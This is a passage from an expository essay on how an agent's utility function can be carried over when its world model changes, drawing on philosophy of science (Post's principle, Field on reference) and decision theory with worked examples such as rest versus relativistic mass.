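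The new function satisfies value correspondence, within a tolerance ε, if there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

|u₁(x) − (a·u₀(φ(x)) + b)| ≤ ε for every outcome x in D.

The vertical bars denote the size of the difference, whatever its sign. The numbers a and b convert the old unit and zero into the new ones. Without them, the walker who doubled every utility and added 20 would fail the test despite making the same choices about the umbrella.

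Because a can be chosen freely, an agent that has become indifferent to everything can pass the test. Such an agent gives every outcome a utility of 0, and if b is 0 and a is tiny, a·u₀ is also close to 0 for any bounded old utilities u₀. Stating the tolerance in old units, as ε/a, closes this loophole. The indifferent agent then passes only if the old utilities of the best and worst outcomes in D differed by at most 2ε/a, which means it hardly cared before which outcome in D occurred. For simplicity, the calculations below use a new unit and zero that make a = 1 and b = 0.

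Each symbol has a counterpart in Hartmann's formula for Post's principle, S* = T(L|Q).

| Post's principle | Value correspondence |
|---|---|
| L, the new theory | u₁ |
| Q, the condition that restricts L to the old theory's domain | x lies in D |
| T, the translation into the old theory's terms | φ, with a and b to convert the units |
| S*, the well-confirmed part of the old theory | u₀, for the old outcomes that φ reaches |
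| The equals sign, which in practice is approximate | "Within ε" |

The match is weakest for S*. Experiments confirmed the old model's predictions about the rooms in D but did not confirm the utilities the agent gave those rooms. Physicists can also base their tolerance on the old model's measured accuracy, as Rosaler does in *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018). Utilities have no measured margin of error, so the agent or its designer has to choose ε.

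In economics, Dietrich (2018) derived a similar condition in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, which studies agents whose concepts of outcomes change, for instance because they start to notice distinctions they used to overlook. He showed that if these agents satisfy six axioms, the utilities of outcomes they still recognize change only in unit and zero point. This is value correspondence with ε = 0 and a map φ that leaves each outcome unchanged. For a single change of concepts, one can always choose units that make *a* equal to 1, but Dietrich notes that there may be no single scale that works across a whole family of changes.

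Dietrich also points out that the rule constrains nothing when none of the old outcomes survives. An agent in an ontological crisis is in this position, so value correspondence needs a bridge map.

### Copying the old utilities

Given a single bridge map, some new utility function always meets the requirement. One such function has u₁(x) = u₀(φ(x)) for every x in D and any utilities outside D. The two sides are then equal throughout D, so the requirement holds even with ε = 0. The proof assumes only that φ maps each outcome in D to exactly one old outcome and that u₀ assigns that old outcome a number.

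De Blanc's agent already did this within its classical model, where it gave each arrangement of moving atoms the utility of the resulting temperature.

Value correspondence is therefore coherent once the agent has a bridge map, but the proof also holds for absurd maps. If φ translates a burning building as "the room is at 20 degrees", copying gives the burning building the utility of a comfortable room. Rosaler requires the new model's translated predictions to match the old model's, which would exclude this map because the old laws predict that a room at 20 degrees will still be standing in an hour.

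Copying also preserves the old model's failure to distinguish some outcomes. If φ translates two new outcomes as the same old outcome, both new utilities must lie within ε of the old outcome's utility, so they can differ by at most 2ε. Suppose the agent used to give every room at 20 degrees a utility of 10, and its new model reveals that one such room in ten contains carbon monoxide. Value correspondence with a small ε prevents the agent from caring much about the difference. The agent could avoid this by removing the poisoned rooms from D, but the old model predicted their temperature accurately, so its record of prediction gives no reason to remove them.

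Dietrich's rule doesn't constrain the agent's new utilities here, because one old outcome has split into two that the agent didn't previously recognize. He also describes a stricter "classical" condition, under which the utility of a coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains. Clean rooms could then have a utility of 12 and poisoned ones −8, since 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10. This is more sensible than giving both rooms 10, but Dietrich doubts that it is realistic. An agent that had never heard of carbon monoxide would have had to value rooms as if it already knew about the gas.

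### Two maps for one old concept

The proof fails if the agent must respect two bridge maps at once. Dai's coin-collecting robot could translate "coin" as "small metal disc" or as "small piece of legal tender". Suppose it used to assign a utility of 10 to a coin in the jar and 0 to no coin, and it now finds a worthless metal token and a plastic coin that shops accept.

| New outcome | Old utility if coins are metal discs | Old utility if coins are legal tender |
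|---|---|---|
| The token is in the jar | 10 | 0 |
| The plastic coin is in the jar | 0 | 10 |

The token's new utility would have to be within ε of both 10 and 0, which is impossible if ε is less than 5. In general, if two maps assign one outcome old utilities more than 2ε apart, no new utility function can satisfy both. Choosing a different unit and zero for each map does not help here, because one map requires the robot to prefer the token and the other requires it to prefer the plastic coin, and multiplying utilities by a positive a cannot reverse their order.

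The robot can restore consistency by shrinking D until it contains only outcomes on which the maps agree to within 2ε. If the metal discs and the legal tender in its owner's house were the same objects, the smaller D still covers everything the robot used to deal with. But the requirement then gives it no guidance about tokens and plastic coins.

Rosaler examines a similar situation in physics. Physicists can recover the Newtonian description of a slow charged particle, such as a proton, from relativistic quantum mechanics by going through either ordinary quantum mechanics or relativistic classical mechanics. The particle's relativistic wave function has four components. The bridge map for the route through ordinary quantum mechanics calculates the particle's position and momentum from two of these components, while the bridge map for the other route uses all four. But if the particle is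 slow and its wave is narrowly concentrated, the two extra components contribute so little that the results nearly agree.

Rosaler argues that the routes ought to agree. There is a fact about which quantities in the new theory represent the particle's position, and the routes are only different ways to describe the system. A similar fact probably doesn't settle what the robot meant by "coin", since nothing in its old surroundings distinguished metal discs from legal tender.

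### Same ranking, same utilities, same choices

Agreement between an old and a new utility function can have three strengths:

- Same ranking: the agent puts the outcomes in D in the same order as before.
- Same utilities: the new function satisfies value correspondence, so the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes also survive, within the tolerance.
- Same choices: the agent chooses between acts as it did before.

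An agent can keep the same ranking and still choose differently, as the walker with the umbrella did. Learning a new distinction alone can cause this. Dietrich describes an agent that thinks of the numbers from 0 to 100, which could be amounts of money, only as ranges, and sets each range's utility by counting up from the lowest. Suppose it starts with four ranges and then learns to divide one of them at 40.

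| Range | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 1 | 1 |
| 25–50 | 2 | 2 for 25–40, 3 for 40–50 |
| 50–75 | 3 | 4 |
| 75–100 | 4 | 5 |

The three undivided ranges keep their order. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure amount in the range 50–75 and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 75–100 and a 0.3 chance of 0–25. Before the change, the gamble had an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, so the agent preferred it to the sure amount, which had a utility of 3. After the change, the gamble has an expected utility of 3.8 and the sure amount has a utility of 4, so the agent prefers the sure amount. Its choice changed because it learned to distinguish two amounts that neither option can produce.

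Value correspondence with ε = 0 rules out this reversal. With a positive ε, some preferences may still change. Suppose the old utilities of two outcomes differ by g. In the worst case, the better outcome loses ε and the worse one gains ε, which reduces the gap to g − 2ε. The agent is certain to keep its preference if g is greater than 2ε. With old utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0 and a tolerance of 0.1, a near-tie can reverse:

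| Outcome | Old utility | Permitted range | Possible new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 9.9 |
| B | 9.9 | 9.8 to 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 |

The agent used to prefer A to B and may now prefer B to A, but it will still prefer both to C. The reversal loses little utility by the agent's old standards, because an outcome it now prefers was at most 2ε worse than the alternative.

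Small deviations can add up if the agent changes its model repeatedly. If each new function is within 0.1 of the previous one, the fifty-first can be 5.1 away from the original, which is enough to reverse a preference for an outcome worth 10 over one worth 0. The agent can prevent this drift by comparing each new function with the original instead of the previous one. But the domain in which it can make the comparison may shrink. Rosaler shows that when physicists chain two reductions, the combined domain contains only states that lie in the domain of the later reduction and translate into the domain of the earlier one.

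The strongest condition, same choices, resembles what Dietrich calls faithful preferences. An agent's new preferences are faithful to its old ones if it ranks all the acts it could already conceive of in the same order as before. If acts lead only to outcomes in D and the probabilities stay the same, the same utilities (with ε = 0) guarantee the same choices. The reverse also holds, up to the choice of unit and zero, because an agent's choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of its utility gaps. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when an act may lead outside D.

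### A small chance of leaving the old domain

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give Columbus as an example of someone who met an outcome he had not considered. Before he sailed, he could weigh the chances of sinking, turning back, losing some of his ships or reaching India, but not the chance of discovering a new continent.

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky act and a sure outcome in D with a utility of 10. The risky act almost always leads to an outcome in D with a utility of 0, but has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome outside D. The agent's old model left out this possibility, so the agent used to value the risky act at 0 and choose the sure 10. Its new utility function agrees exactly with the old one on D, but gives the outcome outside D a utility of 10⁸. The risky act now has an expected utility of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁸ = 100, so the agent takes it.

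Agreement on every outcome in D therefore does not guarantee agreement on choices. The problem could be widespread, since most real acts have some tiny chance of an outcome that the old model did not cover. Physicists do not face this problem when they predict the path of a slow body. They need relativity to match Newton's theory at low speeds, but the theories' divergence near the speed of light does not matter unless the body gets that fast. But an act's expected utility depends on all its possible outcomes, and an extreme enough utility can outweigh any small probability.

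The agent can avoid the problem if its utilities are bounded. Suppose both utility functions stay between −K and K everywhere, and each of the two acts being compared has at most a probability δ of leading outside D.

1. Inside D, the two functions differ by at most ε. This changes the expected utility of an act by at most ε.
2. With probability at most δ, the new model predicts an outcome outside D where the old model predicted something else. The utility can then change by at most 2K, from one limit to the other, which changes the expected utility by at most 2δK.
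3. The expected utility of each act therefore changes by at most ε + 2δK. In the worst case the better act loses this amount and the worse act gains it.

The agent will choose as before if the old gap between the acts was greater than 2ε + 4δK. The table gives the gap needed when ε is 0.1.

| Limit on utilities, K | Chance of leaving D, δ | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 0.2004 |
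| 100 | 1 in 100 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 20.2 |
| 10⁸ | One in a million | 400.2 |

If utilities are limited to 100, a one-in-a-million chance of leaving D hardly matters, and a preference with a gap of 10 is safe. The same preference is not safe if that chance is 1 in 20, or if utilities can reach 10⁸.

The limit is an additional restriction on values outside D, and it has a drawback. If Columbus had set K based on the outcomes he already knew, he could not have valued discovering a continent above the best voyage to India he could imagine.

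### Whether the models agree about probabilities

The first step of the derivation assumes that both models give the outcomes in D the same probabilities, apart from the share that the new model moves outside D. This is a substantial assumption. *Technical model refinement formalism*, a post on an AI alignment forum, treats a probability distribution as one of a model's three parts, and an agent that replaces its model may well replace the distribution too.

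Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 5 and a gamble that yields either 10 or 0. Under its old model, the chance of getting 10 is 0.6, so the gamble is worth 6 and the agent takes it. Under its new model, the chance is 0.4, so the gamble is worth 4 and the agent switches to the sure 5. Its values are the same, and only its estimate of the odds has changed. A fair test of whether values survive should therefore hold the probabilities fixed.

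Large disagreements about common events in D should be rare, because the old model worked well there. Large disagreements about unlikely events are more plausible, because a model can pass a thousand tests and still be badly wrong about something that happens once in a million trials.

The assumption holds exactly in Karni and Vierø's theory. When an agent discovers new possibilities, it scales down the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor. If two old states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new possibilities receive 0.1 in total, the old states drop to 0.54 and 0.36, and their ratio stays the same. Karni and Vierø compare this to Bayesian updating in reverse, since a Bayesian who rules out some possibilities scales up the rest by the same factor. Their theory does not determine how much probability the new possibilities should receive, so δ has to come from elsewhere.

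The agent's new utility function in this theory also extends the old one, giving the old outcomes the same utilities as before. Karni and Vierø derive these results from the usual axioms of expected utility and two further axioms:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before.
- Awareness consistency: the agent keeps its preference between two acts if they have the same results as each other in all the newly discovered states.

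Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences* that the consistency axiom, together with the axioms of expected utility, already implies invariant risk preferences. So an agent that keeps its choices wherever the new possibilities make no difference must also keep its ranking of lotteries over old outcomes.

Neither axiom requires the agent to keep choosing the sure 10 over the risky act. The two acts have different results in the new states, so the consistency axiom does not apply to them. The theorems also show only what follows if an agent accepts the axioms, not that an agent makes a mistake by violating them.

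### Utilities that jump

In many reductions, the new theory's quantities approach but do not equal the old theory's. The agent's utilities then approach their old values only if its utility function is continuous, which means roughly that a small enough change in the quantity makes an arbitrarily small change in utility.

Suppose an agent wants a room at 20 degrees and loses one unit of utility for each degree of error. If the temperatures in the old and new models differ by at most 0.01 degrees throughout D, the utilities differ by at most 0.01. For this agent, lowering the limit on the temperature difference lowers the limit on the utility difference by the same amount.

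Another agent wants two containers of gas to have exactly the same temperature. It gives exact equality a utility of 10 and everything else 0. In classical thermodynamics, two bodies left in contact reach the same temperature, so the agent expects to get 10. Suppose it then adopts the kinetic theory, with a bridge law that identifies temperature with the molecules' mean kinetic energy at each moment. The mean kinetic energies keep fluctuating, typically by a few parts in a trillion for a litre of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure.

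The relative fluctuations shrink as the number of atoms grows, but the two mean energies are almost never exactly equal. The agent's utility therefore stays at 0 for any finite number of atoms and jumps to 10 only in the infinite limit. The jump comes from the utility function rather than from a singular limit in the physics, since the temperature difference shrinks smoothly toward zero.

The agent can still copy the old utilities, but the result depends on the bridge map. A map that ignores differences of a few parts in a trillion translates the new outcome as "equal temperatures", which has utility 10, while a map that keeps every decimal place translates it as "unequal temperatures", which has utility 0. Rosaler accepts that a bridge map in physics has a small "halo" of alternatives, all of which reproduce the old behaviour within the margin of error. A physicist can use any of them, but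 for this agent, two maps in the same halo can give utilities that differ by 10. No new utility function can match both to within ε unless ε is at least 5.

The agent could decide to want the temperatures to be as nearly equal as possible, which would make its utility function continuous. But that would be a new goal, since the old function gave nearly equal temperatures no more utility than temperatures 50 degrees apart.

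## Why agreement in the old domain does not fix values outside it

Value correspondence constrains a new utility function only on the old domain, D. If a function satisfies this requirement, changing its utilities outside D to any other numbers produces another function that does too. So for any two outcomes outside D, some permitted functions rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

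Disagreement outside the old domain matters because it arises between ordinary physical quantities, not just contrived functions. In special relativity, two such quantities match Newtonian mass at low speed but differ from each other at high speed.

### An agent that wants mass

Suppose an agent with a Newtonian world model can keep one object, and its utility is that object's mass in kilograms. The agent then learns special relativity and finds two quantities that could be the mass it valued. An object's rest mass, m₀, is the mass measured by someone moving with it, and doesn't depend on its speed. Its relativistic mass is γm₀, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and grows without limit as the object's speed, v, approaches the speed of light, c.

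Let the old domain contain objects of up to 100 kilograms that move slower than 0.001c, or about 300 kilometres a second. At that speed, γ exceeds 1 by half a millionth, so the rest mass and relativistic mass of a 100-kilogram object differ by 0.05 grams. With a tolerance of one gram, both satisfy value correspondence.

Now the agent must choose between a 2 kg object at rest and an object with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.9c, where γ is about 2.29. The table includes two more functions that stay within the tolerance.

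| New utility function | 2 kg object at rest | 1 kg object at 0.9c | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest mass, m₀ | 2 | 1 | The object at rest |
| Relativistic mass, γm₀ | 2 | 2.29 | The moving object |
| γ³m₀ | 2 | 12.1 | The moving object |
| m₀/γ | 2 | 0.44 | The object at rest |

The object at rest lies inside the old domain, so every permitted function gives it a utility of about 2. The lighter object is moving and lies outside the domain, so its utility could be anything. Maximizing rest mass and maximizing relativistic mass lead to the same choice until the lighter object passes 0.866c, where γ reaches 2. Beyond that speed, they can lead to very different behavior. An agent that wants rest mass would look for bigger rocks, while one that wants relativistic mass might build a particle accelerator. A proton in the Large Hadron Collider has a relativistic mass about 7,000 times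 its rest mass.

A stricter tolerance does not settle the choice between rest mass and relativistic mass. The two differ slightly at every speed above zero, so a tolerance of zero would rule one of them out. But to apply that tolerance, the agent needs a bridge map that assigns each slow object an exact Newtonian mass, and only the mass the map assigns, rest or relativistic, passes the test. The agent would therefore have already made the choice when it picked the map.

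### Why no experiment can choose

Physicists also meet rival formulas that agree for slow bodies and differ for fast ones, such as the Newtonian and relativistic formulas for kinetic energy. But they can find out which is right outside the old domain by accelerating a particle to 0.9c, letting it hit a target and measuring the energy it deposits.

In relativity, the object has both a rest mass of 1 kg and a relativistic mass of 2.29 kg, so the agent's two candidates are not rival predictions. Any experimental result on the object has the same probability whether the agent ought to value rest mass or relativistic mass. By Bayes' theorem, such evidence leaves the relative odds of the two hypotheses unchanged, so no amount of it can help the agent choose.

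Physicists disagree about which quantity should be called "mass", though they agree about the measurements. Strassler, a particle physicist, reports that people in his field use only the mass that doesn't change with speed. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends using the term for the quantity that increases with speed, arguing that mass measures a body's resistance to acceleration.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, doubts that such questions usually have an objectively right answer. He compares "caloric" with "electricity". Scientists once took both words to refer to fluids, and later learned that neither fluid exists. They dropped "caloric" and kept "electricity", and Papineau suspects that the difference had more to do with how the innovators wanted to present themselves than with the facts. He argues that this does not threaten science, because scientists are only deciding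 how to use a word.

That is right for physicists, who can calculate with both quantities whatever they call them, but it doesn't help the agent, which has to choose between the two objects.

### What did the old word refer to?

The agent might hope to settle the matter by working out what "mass" meant in its old model. If the word referred to rest mass, the agent could conclude that it had always wanted rest mass without knowing it.

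In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word had no such hidden meaning. His argument, as reconstructed by Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, runs as follows:

1. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity this is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass.
2. Newton also held that a body's mass does not depend on its speed. This is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.
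3. Many of his other claims, such as the result of weighing something on a balance, are true on either reading.
4. There is therefore no basis for choosing between the readings, and no fact about which quantity he meant.

Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass, and fully denoted neither. He distinguished this from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has one definite meaning on each occasion, like "bank" in a conversation about rivers, whereas every use of Newton's word partially denoted both quantities.

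On Field's view, much of what Newton wrote was definitely true, because it is true on both readings. Some of the agent's comparisons are definitely true for the same reason. On either reading, a 3 kg object at rest has more mass than the 1 kg object at 0.9c. But there is no fact about whether the moving object has more mass than the 2 kg one.

Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) gives an example from before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. At the Earth's surface the two are almost exactly proportional, but a 3 kg rock on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg rock on Earth and only about half its weight. Field thought there was no fact about which rock was "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. An agent that wanted the heaviest rock would therefore have had the same trouble in the move to Newtonian physics. Field added that future physicists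 may find distinctions that we miss, in which case an agent that settles on rest mass today may have to choose again.

Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact meanings that nobody can discover, so there would be an unknowable fact about what the old word meant. Field found this unbelievable, and insisted that a fact nobody can check is different from the absence of any fact. For example, Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was anything to verify. The agent doesn't need to settle this dispute, since it could not act on an unknowable fact.

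### Replies to Field

According to Ryan, John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton meant rest mass, though they allowed that partial denotation was possible in principle. They may be right about Newton, who left many writings that scholars can search for evidence of what he meant. The agent's old utility function provides much less evidence. It assigns a number to each Newtonian mass, and no Newtonian outcome distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass.

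Papineau raised a different objection in 1979. Field believed that many current scientific terms are also indeterminate, and "rest mass" may be one of them. If so, Papineau argued, Field cannot use today's terms to show that any of Newton's statements were definitely true. Ryan finds this convincing. The objection seems less damaging for statements about the old domain, because physicists would expect any future refinement of "rest mass" to give the same result for an object on a balance.

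Causal theories of reference offer another way to resist Field. On Hilary Putnam's version, a scientific term refers to whatever people were in causal contact with when they introduced it, even if most of their beliefs about it were false. *Reference* (1998), Michael Devitt's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if a whole theory determines what its terms refer to, one error in it could leave every term referring to nothing. The agent would then have to conclude that it had never wanted anything real. A causal theory avoids this, since Newtonians were plainly in contact with something when they weighed things.

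But it doesn't determine whether that something was rest mass or relativistic mass. Every object on a Newtonian's balance had both, and the two were practically equal. Devitt himself adopted Field's idea, holding that a term partially refers to two things if its causal history leads back to both.

Philip Kitcher proposed that one word can refer to different things on different occasions, depending on what the speaker mainly intended. He applied this to "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for the gas we call oxygen. The phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley was talking about the gas he had collected, but to nothing when he meant air with its phlogiston removed. One could similarly say that Newton meant relativistic mass when he calculated momentum and rest mass when he called mass constant. This might be a good way to read Newton, but the agent has only one goal, "as much mass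 as possible", and never used it in a context that favours either reading.

Several philosophers have argued that causal contact and descriptions together fix a term's reference. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, defends such a theory because purely causal theories make it too easy for a term to refer, and purely descriptive ones cannot explain how terms keep their reference when theories change. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues that adding descriptions still does not give a satisfactory account. For mass, the referent depends on which description is used. Newton accepted both "what stays the same when a body speeds up" and "what you multiply by velocity to get momentum," but the first picks out rest mass and the second picks out relativistic mass.

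### Simplicity, symmetry and natural kinds

If the old word does not determine which extension to use, the agent needs another reason to prefer one. It could choose the simplest, which rules out contrived functions, such as one that equals rest mass up to half the speed of light and zero beyond it. Rest mass also looks simpler than relativistic mass, since m₀ is a shorter formula than m₀/√(1 − v²/c²).

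Relativistic mass becomes the simpler quantity if the agent describes objects by their energy E and momentum p. It is then E/c², while rest mass is √(E² − p²c²)/c². Each quantity is simple in the vocabulary that treats it as basic, so the agent cannot use simplicity to choose between them until it has chosen a vocabulary.

Symmetry is a stronger consideration. In relativity, the laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity, and none of them is "really" at rest. To someone travelling with the 1 kg object, that object is at rest and the 2 kg object is moving at 0.9c. Their relativistic masses are then 1 kg and 4.59 kg, so the ranking is reversed. Their rest masses are 1 kg and 2 kg for both observers. If the agent requires that its preferences not depend on who is describing the objects, it has to reject relativistic mass and choose the 2 kg object.

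An agent could value a quantity that depends on the observer. Kinetic energy depends on the observer even in Newtonian physics, and wanting a fast-moving object is coherent. The agent could measure all speeds relative to the Earth or to itself, though if it chose itself, its preferences would change whenever it boarded a fast spacecraft. Petkov accepts that relativistic mass varies with the observer and does not regard this as a fault, because acceleration varies too.

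Even an agent that insists on symmetry must decide how to total the mass of several objects once it can own more than one. Suppose a box of negligible mass contains two objects, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, moving in opposite directions at 0.9c. The objects' rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the rest mass of the box and its contents is 4.59 kg because it includes the objects' kinetic energy. All observers agree on each total, and in Newtonian physics the two totals were equal. If offered either the box or a 3 kg object at rest, an agent that adds up the rest masses of the parts takes the 3 kg object, while one that uses the rest mass of the whole takes the box.

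Another criterion is naturalness. Papineau notes that theories of reference have to restrict the candidates to natural properties, or almost anything could satisfy a definition. Even then, he finds that rest mass and relativistic mass both fit the Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to amount of matter. Naturalness does not clearly favor either one. Every electron has the same rest mass, and physicists use rest mass to tell kinds of particle apart, which is a reason to call it more natural. But relativistic mass is just energy in different units, and energy is as central to physics as any quantity. It is also unclear why an agent should prefer natural properties, since people value things like coins and birthdays, which are not natural kinds.

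### The reasons for wanting mass

An agent that wanted mass for some further purpose can ask which quantity serves that purpose. If it wanted material to build with, it should choose the 2 kg object, because motion does not add atoms. If it wanted something whose total never changes, energy is the better successor. When a uranium nucleus splits, the rest masses of the pieces add up to about a thousandth less than before, but the total energy stays the same.

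Sometimes the agent's purpose also has more than one meaning in the new theory. Suppose the agent wanted an object that is hard to push. In relativity, a moving body's resistance to a push is γm₀ if the push is sideways and γ³m₀ if it is along the direction of motion. At 0.9c, these are 2.29 kg and 12.1 kg for the 1 kg object. Both exceed 2 kg, so the purpose still favours the moving object in the original choice. But if the alternative were a 10 kg object at rest, the answer would depend on the direction of the push.

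Of all the tie-breakers, consulting the agent's reasons for valuing mass seems the most likely to give an answer the agent would recognize as its own. But an agent that formed its reasons in a Newtonian model could not have considered what only relativity revealed, such as the energy of a body at rest, E = m₀c². The method also does not apply to an agent that valued mass for its own sake, since it has no further purpose to consult. Nor does it help to ask, as Yudkowsky does, what that agent would have valued had it always known relativity, because its designers could have written either function.

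### Keeping more than one extension

The agent could give each extension a weight instead of choosing one. If rest mass has weight w and relativistic mass has weight 1 − w, the 1 kg object at 0.9c has a utility of w × 1 + (1 − w) × 2.29. This exceeds 2, the utility of the object at rest, only if w is below about 0.23. With equal weights, the agent takes the object at rest.

If Field is right, there is no fact about which quantity the agent "really" valued, so the weights can only express a compromise, not the probability that the agent valued each one.

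Weights are also meaningful only if the utility functions share a scale. Each function has an arbitrary unit, so before adding two of them the agent has to decide how much one unit of the first is worth in units of the second. Both functions agree about slow objects, which belong to the old domain, so the agent can set the value of a slow kilogram to 1 in each. Alternatively, it can assign 0 to having nothing and 1 to the best available option in each function, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

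Suppose the agent gives rest mass a weight of 0.95, and the 1 kg object now moves at 0.9999c, where γ is 70.7.

| | 2 kg object at rest | 1 kg object at 0.9999c |
|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | 2 | 1 |
| Relativistic mass | 2 | 70.7 |
| Weighted sum, with a slow kilogram as the unit | 2 | 4.49 |
| Weighted sum, with each function scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.951 | 0.525 |

On the first scale, the agent chooses the moving object, even though relativistic mass has a weight of only 0.05. On the second, it chooses the 2 kg object at rest. Value correspondence does not determine which scale to use, because both sums are proportional to mass for slow objects. Switching from the first scale to the second has the same effect as keeping the first and raising the weight of rest mass from 0.95 to 0.9985. The second scale is also odd because its ranking of these two objects can depend on what else is available.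 Adding a 50 kg object at rest would reverse their order, with the moving object scoring 0.069 and the 2 kg object 0.039.

The agent can avoid weights by leaving its preferences incomplete. It would prefer one object to another only if the first ranks higher under every extension on its list, much as Field counts a comparison as true only if it holds on both readings. With rest mass and relativistic mass on the list, the agent prefers a 3 kg object at rest to the 1 kg object at 0.9c, but has no preference between the moving object and the 2 kg object. This adds no arbitrary numbers, but the agent still has to decide what goes on the list. If it adds γ³m₀, which is 12.1 kg for the moving object, it no longer prefers the 3 kg object to the moving one.

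Having no preference is different from being indifferent, and it can lead to bad trades. Suppose the agent owns the 2 kg object and is offered the 1 kg object at 0.9c in exchange. It has no preference, so it may accept. It may then swap the moving object for a 1.5 kg object at rest, which has more rest mass but less relativistic mass. It has now traded 2 kg at rest for 1.5 kg at rest, which is worse on both readings. It can prevent this by refusing any object that is worse on every reading than one it has already given up. But then two agents with the same values, holding the same moving object, may respond differently to the same offer because only one of them used to own the 2 kg object.

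## What shared predictions guarantee about concepts

Value correspondence presupposes a bridge map between the two world models. An agent that has just replaced its model has no such map, but it could try to work one out from the old and new models, which predict much the same observations. This can succeed only if the new model contains something that corresponds to whatever the old utility function depended on. Shared predictions don't guarantee that it does, because models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures, so the agent needs some further reason to believe the correspondence exists.

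### Fitting a map to two models

De Blanc proposed finding the map by computer search. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the action and the previous state determine the probability of each new state, and the new state determines the probability of each sensory signal. Both models use the same actions and signals, so the agent can compare the models even if their states have nothing in common.

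The bridge map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes the other way. With these maps, the agent can predict the result of an act by translating the current state into the old model, predicting with that model, and translating the prediction back. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model and predicting through the new one, and the translated states should produce the right sensory signals.

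De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, the divergence is the sum of P(x) × log₂[P(x)/Q(x)] over all outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions are the same. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Each toss therefore provides an average of 0.74 bits of evidence against the model, enough to multiply the odds against it by about 1.7. De Blanc's program adjusts both maps to make the sum of all the divergences as small as it can.

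In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The search got stuck in several different places, and the table below shows the best map from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

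| Cell in the new model | Translation into the old model | New utility, goal at right end | New utility, goal in old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc checked this result only against the intuition that standing at the right end was the most plausible goal and that standing one step short of it was barely plausible. The intuition is reasonable, but it comes from people who know what the ends of corridors are for, and the divergences don't include that knowledge.

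De Blanc also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the ends, which the agent can see, but much less for the cells between them. The middle cell of the new corridor maps back to itself with probability only 0.28, and otherwise almost always to one of its neighbours.

A search of this kind returns its best map even when no good map exists. A large remaining mismatch gives some warning of this, but the agent would be better off knowing in advance which of its concepts any good predictor must contain.

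### Two theorems about what must survive

John Wentworth wanted a theorem to support the slogan "it all adds up to normality", which expresses the expectation that new models reproduce the old ones wherever the old ones worked. He wanted it to cover the models' internal structure, since agreement in their predictions is trivial when both have to fit the same data. He thought that if the concept of a flower helps people predict the world, every sufficiently good model should have some structure that corresponds to flowers, even if flowers are not basic in it. In 2020 he proved two limited results of this kind.

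One of them concerns latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly. In an example from *A visual guide to natural latents*, someone records the height and flower colour of many plants. Tulips are red and under a metre tall, while sunflowers are yellow and generally over a metre and a half. Height and colour are therefore correlated, and the latent variable "species" explains why. The table gives made-up probabilities for a garden with equal numbers of tulips and sunflowers.

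| | Under 0.5 m | 0.5–1 m | 1.5–2 m | Over 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale red | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep red | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale yellow | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Deep yellow | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The numbers fall into two blocks, and height and colour are independent within each block. For example, a pale red flower is just as likely to be short as a deep red one. Wentworth proved that whenever a table has this form, every latent variable that explains the dependence between the two observations determines which block a plant belongs to.

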